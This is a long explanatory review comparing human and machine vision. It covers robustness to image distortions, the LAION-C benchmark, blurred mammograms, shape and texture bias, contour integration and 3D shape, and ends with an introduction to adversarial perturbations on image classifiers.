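Geirhos and colleagues used the 16-icon task to test twelve distortions over 82,880 trials. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. The study compared their performance with that of VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, which had been trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

People and networks did about equally well when photographs lost their colour or had it swapped for the opposite colours. People were slightly ahead on low-contrast images and on two distortions that alter the wave patterns that make up an image. Their lead was larger on random noise, blur, rotation, images reduced to fine detail, and three kinds of scrambling called eidolons.

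As the distortions grew stronger, each network's answers also became concentrated in a few of the 16 categories, while people's answers remained fairly evenly spread. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle".

The networks might have failed only because they had not been trained on distorted images. To test this, the researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it was trained on, so the network's design did not prevent it from recognizing distorted images. But the improvement rarely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which makes every pixel a little brighter or darker.

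More variety in training did not solve the problem. One network learned to handle eight kinds of image at once, but it scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise left out of its training. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions is not enough, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. People seem to manage without such training. For example, someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise things through it.

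### Larger training sets close the gap in accuracy

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison in 2021 to 52 models, with 90 people and 85,120 trials. Twelve of its 17 sets of images came from the 2018 experiments. The researchers collected new human answers for these because different people had originally seen different images, so their errors couldn't be compared image by image. The other five sets were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and photographs with the texture of a different object. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

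The table shows five of the models. Accuracy and error consistency are averages over the 17 sets, leaving out undistorted images and those on which people scored below 20%.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
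| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ViT-L was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student was far more accurate. The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Even networks of standard design were more accurate than before when trained on 14 million to 940 million images, most of them not deliberately distorted. This weakens the pessimistic conclusion of 2018, although the larger collections probably contained some greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

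Other promising methods helped less. Networks trained mainly on unlabelled images handled distortions about as well as standard ones. Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes computed to mislead the network, made networks worse at recognising distorted images. Accuracy was 50.1% with the strongest version, compared with 54.5% for a matching network trained without such changes.

### More accurate, but not always more human

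κ measures how far errors fall on the same images. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) put the average κ between people at about 0.39 on this benchmark. They treat it as a noise ceiling, the best score to expect from a model given how much people disagree. CLIP came closest in 2021, at 0.281. Noisy Student, the most accurate model in the table, had a κ hardly higher than that of AlexNet, the least accurate.

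The averages combine two different patterns. People were still more accurate than the networks on five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blur and images with conflicting textures), and the more accurate a network was on these, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other twelve, the best networks were more accurate than people, and greater accuracy did not make a network's errors more like people's. This is partly because κ cannot reach 1 when one observer makes far fewer errors than the other. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because networks about as accurate as people did not come closer to the human level of κ on those twelve sets.

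Many different networks failed on the same images, and the researchers suspected that this was because networks pick up the same shortcuts from the same training data. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 that were both trained on ImageNet, but only 0.44 between two ResNet-50s trained on different images, one of them on photographs repainted in artistic styles. The difference almost vanished on silhouettes (0.71 against 0.67), so training data is probably only part of the explanation.

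CLIP's more human-like errors are also hard to explain. Noisy Student was trained on a similar number of images, so the amount of training data alone can't explain them. The researchers had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but that model did little better than an ordinary ResNet-50. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer also did poorly. CLIP's advantage seems to come from the combination of its design and its training on images with captions.

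### LAION-C and the search for new distortions

By the 2020s, the standard test of this kind was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as compression marks to ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues found pictures with all these kinds of distortion on the web, so a model might score well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar pictures, rather than because it can cope with new distortions.

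To make LAION-C, they started with 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, partly different from those of 2018, and applied six more unusual distortions at five strengths each:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the photograph sideways and pulls its colour layers apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short, bent vertical strokes.
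- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.

To check that these images were unusual, the researchers measured how far they were from LAION, the collection of web images, in a network's internal features. LAION-C was about 70 units away, while ImageNet-C was only about 40. Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, but this is weaker evidence because an image can be hard without being unfamiliar. Both checks concern LAION, so neither shows what was in the training data of a commercial model such as GPT-4o.

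Nineteen students each completed 600 trials, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, over twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and then had two seconds to click on an icon.

### Who leads on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 classifiers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but published scores by distortion for only 16 of the classifiers and the two multimodal models. The next table compares people with the best of these 18 models. It also shows EVA-G, a large vision transformer that had the highest overall score.

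| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | |

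The best person and the best model were within five points of each other on the mosaic, glitched and vertical lines distortions. When the vertical lines distortion was strongest, people outscored every model. On the other three distortions, the best model was 18 to 41 points ahead.

However, half of the 18 models scored below the average person overall, including a ResNet-50 with 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both a little above the average person. Both also made mistakes that people would find strange. Gemini labelled a fish in a mild mosaic a dog, and its explanation was that the head and front legs were visible. On stickers, both tended to name something shown in the patches rather than the subject of the photograph underneath.

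The main text reports that error consistency between people and the various models ranged from 0 to 0.4, but the results caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. The low end of the range supports this, but only one person saw each image, so the study has no measure of error consistency between people. If that was also around 0.4, the most human-like models would agree with people nearly as much as people agree with one another.

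### How well the machine lead holds up

The comparison is between the best of many models and the best of about six people per distortion, and the highest score in any group is partly luck. Luck can hardly explain the models' scores, because each classifier judged 21,840 images per distortion. It matters more for people, who each did only 300 trials per distortion, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of almost six points. Taking the highest of so few people's scores therefore probably overstates what the best of them could do. The close results on mosaic, glitched and vertical lines don't establish a lead for either side. The human lead on the strongest vertical lines is also uncertain, since it rests on about 60 trials per person.

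The gaps on the other three distortions are too large to be chance. A larger sample might include someone much better than these students, but on the checkerboard that person would have to beat the best of them by 35 points to match the best model. Overall, EVA-G scored 67.5%, 12 points above the 55.2% for the best human scores combined. That comparison favours people, because no one tried all six distortions and the 55.2% draws on several people, while EVA-G is a single model.

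Combining several people's answers to each image might have raised the human score further. In *DistortBench* (2026), where people named the distortion instead of the object, majority voting raised accuracy from 60.2% for individuals to 65.7%. A similar gain on LAION-C would not close the three large gaps.

A more serious objection is that models could have used the backgrounds. At the greatest strength, stickers covered about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%. A model could be marked correct for answering "boat" based on bits of water visible between the stickers, without recognising the boat. Li and colleagues think that some models did this. They didn't test the models on photographs without backgrounds, so nobody knows how much of their lead on these two distortions comes from recognising objects.

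The researchers ran a control, but it doesn't settle this objection. They further trained ViT-H, a vision transformer, on over 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. On the strongest vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the categories. But that information could be in the background, and the researchers expect that the trained network relied on features people don't use.

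The control is more useful for judging whether people had enough practice. Before the test, people saw only 45 clean images and 45 with distortions that did not appear in the test, but the models in the main comparison had no training on the six test distortions either. If people had practised on thousands of mosaics, the fair comparison would have been with the ViT-H that had also trained on them, which scored 80.6%. No one has made that comparison. The classifiers did have some practice that people lacked, because they had all learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, and the test photographs came from the same collection.

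Some models may also have had practice with hidden objects. EVA-G learned partly by filling in missing parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this helped it with stickers and geometric shapes. The evidence is mixed, because BEiT v2 also learned by filling in missing parts and scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

These objections apply least to the machine lead on the luminance checkerboard, because this distortion doesn't cover any of the image and a model has less need to guess from the background. Li and colleagues suggest that transformers do well because they process an image in patches and can handle light and dark areas separately. That can't be the whole reason, because a large convolutional network also scored well above the best person, at 77.4%. However, the checkerboard may have been less novel than intended. ViT-H scored 88.2% on it before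 the extra training, either because it generalised well or because it had learned from images with similar changes in brightness.

Viewing time is a weaker objection here than in 2021, because people had 2.5 seconds instead of a fifth of a second. That gave them time to move their eyes around the image and think about it. They might have done better still without a limit, but extra time alone probably would not have raised their score from 63% to 98%.

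The best classifiers of 2025 outperformed a small group of students on three artificial distortions, probably with help from image backgrounds on two of them, and roughly tied with the students on the other three. These results are too narrow to show that machines now recognize distorted images better than people do in general.

### Studies from 2026

There seem to be no published LAION-C scores for the multimodal models of 2026. Researchers have instead continued to use the human answers from 2018 and 2021 to study how models fail. Caglar and colleagues repeated part of their analysis of lopsided confusions, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats, on 15 newer networks. The confusions in every family of networks were still more lopsided overall than people's.

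Chang Ortega and colleagues investigated whether a network's training goal affects how closely its errors match people's. A discriminative model learns only to pick the right label, while a generative one learns what images tend to look like. The researchers trained a series of networks with the same design and data, varying only the balance between these two goals. Error consistency on the distorted images was highest for a mixture of the two. Changing the training goal can therefore make a network's errors more human-like without any change to its training images.

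### Blurred mammograms

Distortions can also reveal which information an observer relies on. If removing fine detail from an image changes one observer's answers but not another's, the two were probably using different information. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to breast cancer screening.

Ten radiologists examined mammograms from 720 screening exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. The researchers blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail, at one of nine strengths from none to severe. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen strength, so no one could remember a sharper version. Five networks judged every exam at every strength.

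Some cases are harder than others, and some readers call more cases malignant than others do. To separate these influences from the effect of blur, the researchers fitted a statistical model:

probability of answering "malignant" = σ( *b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν* )

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *b* stands for the type of lesion, *μ* for the individual case and *ν* for the individual reader's habits with that type of lesion. *γ* is the effect of a given strength of blur on that type of lesion. A negative *γ* means blur makes readers less likely to answer "malignant". The researchers also used the model to estimate how well radiologists and networks could still tell malignant cases from the rest.

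The researchers analysed two types of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that look like white specks. Blur made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate on these, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the two used different information. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger and less sharply localised. Blur had almost no effect on how radiologists judged these, but it made the networks less confident and less accurate. When the researchers pooled the two types, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur.

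The researchers trained new networks on blurred mammograms to test whether the original networks had struggled only because such images were unfamiliar. On soft tissue lesions, the new networks did about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images, so finding these lesions did not require fine detail, although the original networks had come to depend on it. On microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, which suggests that the blur had removed information the networks needed.

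In a further test, seven radiologists marked the most suspicious regions, up to three per image, in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside the marked regions harmed the original networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring only the marked regions had much less effect. Much of the fine detail the networks used was therefore outside the regions the radiologists found most suspicious.

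This design avoids some of the problems with LAION-C because Makino and colleagues compared each group with its own results on sharp images, so it doesn't matter whether radiologists or networks score higher. The study's main weakness is the small number of cancers. Only 30 cases had malignant soft tissue lesions, and each radiologist saw each of them at only one level of blur, so a modest effect on radiologists could have gone unnoticed.

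## Whether machines recognise objects by their shape

A photograph of a cat contains several clues to what it shows. The fur is a texture, a pattern that looks much the same from one patch to the next. The outline separates the cat from the background. The global form is how the parts are arranged, with the head at one end of the body, the tail at the other and four legs underneath. An observer can use one of these clues without the others. For example, someone who glimpses a pointed ear through a gap in a fence sees part of the outline but not the global form.

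In ordinary photographs, shape and the other clues to an object's identity nearly always agree, so a network that labels a cat correctly might be using any of them. Some early evidence suggested that networks use shape. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to minute differences in shape. These networks also explained people's judgements of shape on several sets of images where earlier models had mostly failed. Experiments using images in which the clues conflicted soon gave a different result.

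### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape indicates one object and whose texture indicates another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of a second. For man-made objects, the texture often came from a picture of many copies side by side, such as a wall of bottles, because the copies together work as a texture.

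People saw each of the 1,280 images for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The images combined only objects and textures that all four networks in the study recognised when shown separately, so a network's answer would reflect whether it relied more on shape or texture.

Shape bias summarises the answers:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

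Suppose a network classifies 100 of these images. Its answer matches the shape 15 times, the texture 53 times, and neither 32 times. Its shape bias is 15 / (15 + 53), or about 22%. The formula ignores the other 32 answers. A network that gave two shape answers, no texture answers and 98 unrelated ones would have a shape bias of 100%, although it would recognise almost nothing.

| Observer | Shape bias |
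|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. Its next two predictions were an indri, a kind of lemur, and a black swan.

The researchers had also tested plain silhouettes and edge drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. Those results are harder to interpret, because the networks had learned from photographs and might have failed only because the pictures looked unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Many of them were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

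A network that prefers texture may still be able to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

A further test suggests why ordinary training produces so little shape bias. The researchers used a version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to show how an object's parts fit together. The table gives the share of images for which the right label was among a network's top five predictions, when the network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

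| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-50 limited to tiny patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Tiny patches are enough to get most of ImageNet right, so a network can do well in training without learning much about global form.

### How shape bias rose

Later models came much closer to the human figure. In 2023 Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. In 2024 Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested models that generate images from written descriptions. One can classify an image with such a model by adding noise to the image and having the model remove the noise once for each possible description, such as "cat" or "elephant". The description that gives the best reconstruction is the model's answer. One of these models, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, slightly higher than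 people's.

Imagen differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in size, design, training data and training goal, so its score doesn't show which of these matters. Chang Ortega and colleagues isolated the effect of the training goal using the series of networks described in the previous section. A number called α sets the balance, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training. Shape bias rose steadily with α and reached almost 70% in the best mixtures. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to choose labels from local texture, whereas modelling whole images requires it to capture how their parts fit together.

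More shape bias did not always make a network more human-like. On all six tests, overall resemblance to people peaked at an α between the two extremes. The best α was about 0.3 for relying on the same regions of an image as people do, about 0.8 for matching how people's labels vary on ambiguous pictures, and between 0.5 and 0.6 on most of the other tests.

A classifier's shape bias can also rise without the classifier having learned anything new about shape. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wolff and others, which found that filtering fine detail out of a classifier's input partly reproduced the apparent advantage of generative models. Much of an object's texture is fine detail, so the filtering leaves less texture for the classifier to use, and it may give more shape answers as a result.

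### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

A high shape bias does not establish which aspect of shape a network uses. The network could label the cat with elephant skin "cat" because of a pointed ear, regardless of where the ear was. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* by changing the pieces of an outline and their arrangement separately.

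Researchers began with six black silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each by rearranging its parts, which destroyed the overall shape but preserved most of the local edges. In another version, they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. Ten students saw the rearranged silhouettes, ten others saw the sawtooth ones, and all of the students wrote down what each picture showed. The network's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its top five out of 1,000 possible labels.

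| Silhouettes | People, 1 second | People, no time limit | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Jagged edge | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

The paper's text gives 23% instead of 28% in one place, but the scores for the six objects average 28%. The students who saw the rearranged silhouettes also saw 24 intact silhouettes of other objects, and recognised about 97% of them after one second.

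VGG-19's mistakes suggest that it relied on small pieces of outline. For the jagged silhouettes, its guesses often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, whose fur has a similar edge. In an earlier experiment, its guesses for a bear whose outline consisted mostly of straight lines included a warplane, a stretcher and a couch, which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear as a whole.

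The experiment used only six objects and one network, and the scoring favoured the network, which was allowed five guesses while each person was allowed one. It is also debatable whether "camel" is the right answer for a camel with its parts rearranged. Every participant pointed out that the rearranged objects weren't proper examples of their category, so some may have recognised a part but not written down the name. The jagged edges were probably unfamiliar to the network too. These problems make the exact scores unreliable, but they don't easily explain why rearranging the parts had so little effect on VGG-19. The probability it gave the correct label was on average only 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the rearranged ones.

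In *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (2022), Baker and Elder followed this up with animal silhouettes that were whole, fragmented or "Frankenstein". According to *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady-State Visual Evoked Potentials*, a later study of brain activity that reused the idea, the Frankenstein images disrupt the arrangement of an animal's parts by flipping the top and bottom halves. The pieces of outline remain but no longer form a normal animal. The Frankenstein images made people less accurate but had no such effect on the networks.

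The researchers also tried changing the networks' training and design to make them more like the brain. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), none of these changes made the networks sensitive to the arrangement of parts, and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial. Elder suspects that networks would need training on a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

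### Silhouettes in 2026

In September 2026 a team led by Biyu He at New York University, with Mugihiko Kato as first author, published a much larger comparison in *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that the team compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. The team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its usual outline.

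No network reproduced the human pattern of recognition across all the conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. The sample of networks was large and varied, so the earlier results were probably not peculiar to VGG-19. But a silhouette removes texture, colour and inner edges together, so a low score on silhouettes alone cannot show whether a network fails to use global form or depends on the features that were removed.

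n-tv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) asked whether the weakness could be a problem for self-driving cars. A car's cameras usually record colour, texture and movement as well, so the experiment doesn't measure that risk directly. It is most relevant to scenes in which those clues are weak, such as a pedestrian against a low sun.

### Joining up a broken outline

People can often recognise a drawing with most of its lines erased. Psychologists use the term contour integration for joining the remaining pieces into a continuous line. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 50 people and 1,038 networks.

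Researchers removed the backgrounds from photographs of 48 objects in 12 categories and replaced each object's contours with separate elements. One group of 25 people saw short line segments that followed the direction of the contour. The other group saw spots, which have no direction. The number of elements ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the observer then chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be correct 8.3% of the time.

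The researchers tested the networks in two ways. In the first, they translated a network's usual ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. In the second, they used 120 labelled examples at each level of fragmentation to fit a simple classifier to the network's internal activity. This can reveal useful information that is missing from the network's usual labels. The next table gives approximate accuracies, calculated from curves the researchers fitted to the results of people and of networks that others had already trained.

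| Share of elements shown | People | Networks, usual labels | Networks, fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

With very few elements, people did no better than networks that had a fitted classifier. As the number of elements grew, people improved much faster than the networks. People and most networks scored close to 100% on complete contours and full-colour photographs. The networks therefore had difficulty because the contours were broken up, not simply because colour and texture were removed.

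People saw the most fragmented pictures first, so they saw each object several times as it became more complete. This could have helped them, so the researchers tested ten more people in a control experiment to check for such learning.

The networks differed widely in accuracy, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without a fitted classifier, and networks trained on about five billion images began to approach it with one. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) summarise the same comparison more harshly, saying that all the networks were far below people on fragmented images. That fits the typical network but not GPT-4o.

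Accuracy correlated more strongly with the size of the training set (0.81) than with the amount of computation per image (0.33). Differences between families of model design mattered relatively little. These correlations don't prove that more images cause better contour integration, because larger training sets may also contain more drawings and partly hidden objects.

Both people and networks recognised objects more accurately from line segments than from spots. The direction of a segment shows which way the contour continues, so Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy "integration bias". The bias tended to be larger in networks trained on more images, and networks with a larger bias were more accurate on the fragmented objects.

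Integration bias and shape bias are related but distinct. Small networks trained on ordinary and fragmented images acquired a higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, though they became slightly worse at recognising full-colour images. The ResNet-50 had a high shape bias but only about half of people's integration bias, so a network can tend to classify objects by shape rather than texture and still be much worse than people at joining up an outline.

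### Recognising a form from another side

All the tests so far used flat outlines or contours, but shading, shadows and edges inside an object also reveal its shape, especially from an unusual angle. Baker, Cutler and colleagues examined these cues in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, 2026). They used 3D computer models to make 120,000 images of objects from many viewpoints, each with a substituted texture. They found that the cues affect people and artificial systems differently, so a shape bias measured on outlines may not hold for solid objects seen from all sides.

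In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) found a close match between people and a network. Each observer saw three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and had to pick the odd one out. The objects included chairs, cars and invented abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials.

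The successful network, VGGT, is a vision transformer trained on sets of images showing the same scene from different places. For each set, it learned to predict where the cameras were and how far away each point was. It received no training on the odd-one-out task. VGGT also estimates how reliable each distance prediction is, and this confidence tends to be high when two images show the same thing. The researchers gave it the three pictures in pairs and took the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out.

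Accuracy here is rescaled so that 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors. In a choice between three pictures, a score of 79% on this scale means about 86% of answers were correct.

| Observer | Rescaled accuracy |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 28.5% |

VGGT did not differ significantly from people. The first stage of its processing uses DINOv2, a network trained on single images. The large gap between the two networks suggests that VGGT gained most of its ability from learning about multiple views. But part of the gap might come from the scoring, since the researchers judged DINOv2 by the similarity of its internal activity and not by its confidence. Three other networks trained on multiple views did not reach the human level.

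Trials that were hard for VGGT also tended to be hard for people. When the researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups by VGGT's confidence, people were right 63.0% of the time in the group where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% in the group where it was most confident. People took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers. Bonnen and colleagues caution that this may reflect how hard the trials were rather than a shared method. VGGT analyses whole images in one pass, whereas people move their eyes back and forth between them.

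### Whether the results conflict

VGGT's success is consistent with the failures on silhouettes and fragments, because the tasks require different abilities. To name a silhouette, an observer must connect its shape with a category learned from other pictures, without most of the usual clues. In the odd-one-out task, the pictures keep their shading and inner edges, and all the objects are in view. Nobody has to name anything, so a person who had never seen a violin could still tell that two pictures show the same one.

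It is also unclear whether VGGT needs global form to do the task. Bonnen and colleagues found that the network linked the same place on an object across two viewpoints. Matching many such places might be enough to find the odd one out without representing the whole object. Including a Frankenstein version of the object among the pictures could test this. If VGGT matched it to the original as confidently as it matched a true second view, its high accuracy would not be evidence that it is sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

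### Architecture or training

Most of this evidence suggests that training matters more than the network's design. Training on repainted photographs changed the shape bias of a ResNet-50 by almost 60 points, and Chang Ortega and colleagues changed it by altering only the training goal. Contour integration varied much more with the number of training images than with the type of network. VGGT has a general-purpose design with no built-in rules of geometry.

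A network's architecture limits what it can learn about shape. A network that processes only tiny patches cannot learn how distant parts fit together, however it is trained. Ordinary convolutional networks and transformers can combine information from across the whole image, but many of them still do poorly with silhouettes.

Baker and Elder's results are the main reason to doubt that more training of the usual kind will be enough, since their changes to training did not make networks sensitive to the arrangement of parts. But their study dates from 2022, before GPT-4o came close to human performance on fragmented contours. The best commercial models in *More Accurate, Less Human* also agreed closely with people about shape. Neither result shows how such models would respond to Frankenstein silhouettes, which test whether accuracy falls when the parts no longer fit together.

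VGGT offers some support for Elder's suggestion about a wider range of tasks, because it learned to judge distance and camera position instead of naming objects. A more direct test would be to train networks of the same design on the same images, some only to name objects and others also to judge the objects' position and depth. The test would then compare how much each network's performance drops when the objects' parts are rearranged.

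## How tiny computed changes mislead a network

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, limited to a set size and computed to alter a particular model's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and changed them so slightly that people could hardly tell the difference. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their published examples "ostrich".

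### The definition

Let *x* be the list of numbers that encodes an image, each between 0 and 1, and let *y* be the correct label. The model gives *x* the label *f*(*x*). An attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every value *i* in the image.

The limit *ε* is the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4. A targeted attack must also make the model give a label the attacker has chosen, such as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest overall change that would produce the chosen label, without limiting the change to each value.

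The definition assumes that *y* is still the correct label after the change. This is a safe assumption at 4/255 but not at very large budgets. An attacker who could change every pixel completely could replace a cat with a dog, which would make "dog" the correct label.

Random noise can be as small as an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't computed to mislead a model. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51% even though it made the digits hardly readable. Distortions such as blur aren't computed to mislead a model either, and they are usually visible.

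Adversarial images, which show a plainly visible object that the network misclassifies, also differ from unrecognisable images, which contain no object but can still receive a confident label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits. It assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. This was partly because the network had to divide its confidence among ten digits. When the researchers had it score each digit separately, so that it could reject all ten, the share of images given a probability above 50% fell to 68%.

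### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Changing each value *i* by *δᵢ* therefore shifts the score by the sum of *wᵢδᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight on that value. If no value can change by more than *ε*, an attacker increases the score most by raising every value that has a positive weight by *ε* and lowering every value that has a negative weight by *ε*.

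A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose that all the weights have the same size *m*, some positive and some negative, and that each value moves by 4/255. The score then shifts by

- 150,528 × 4/255 × *m* ≈ 2,361*m* if every change has the same sign as its weight
- √150,528 × 4/255 × *m* ≈ 6*m*, typically, if the signs are random.

Random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. Aligned changes are no larger at any one pixel, but their combined effect is about 388 times as great.

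A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but it has a gradient, which gives the direction in which a slight change to each value would increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by *ε* in that direction:

*δ* = *ε* × sign(∇ₓ *J*)

Here *J* is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and ∇ₓ *J* is its gradient with respect to the image. One such step with an *ε* of 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet photograph. On handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 made a network misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

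The linear example is a simplification. Real weights differ in size, and a network's layers are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image does. A shift of 2,361*m* changes the label only if it is larger than the gap between the correct label's score and the next-highest score.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted but proposed another view. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the main assumption of the linear explanation. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, so the output follows a different straight-line rule in each region of possible images. The 2019 paper found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, requires them to lie in the same one. It also found that a line in the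 adversarial direction crosses more regions than a line in a random direction. The networks are therefore not linear over the distance between the two images. A weaker version of the explanation can still be right, because the success of one-step attacks suggests that the gradient at the original image is often accurate enough to find an adversarial one.

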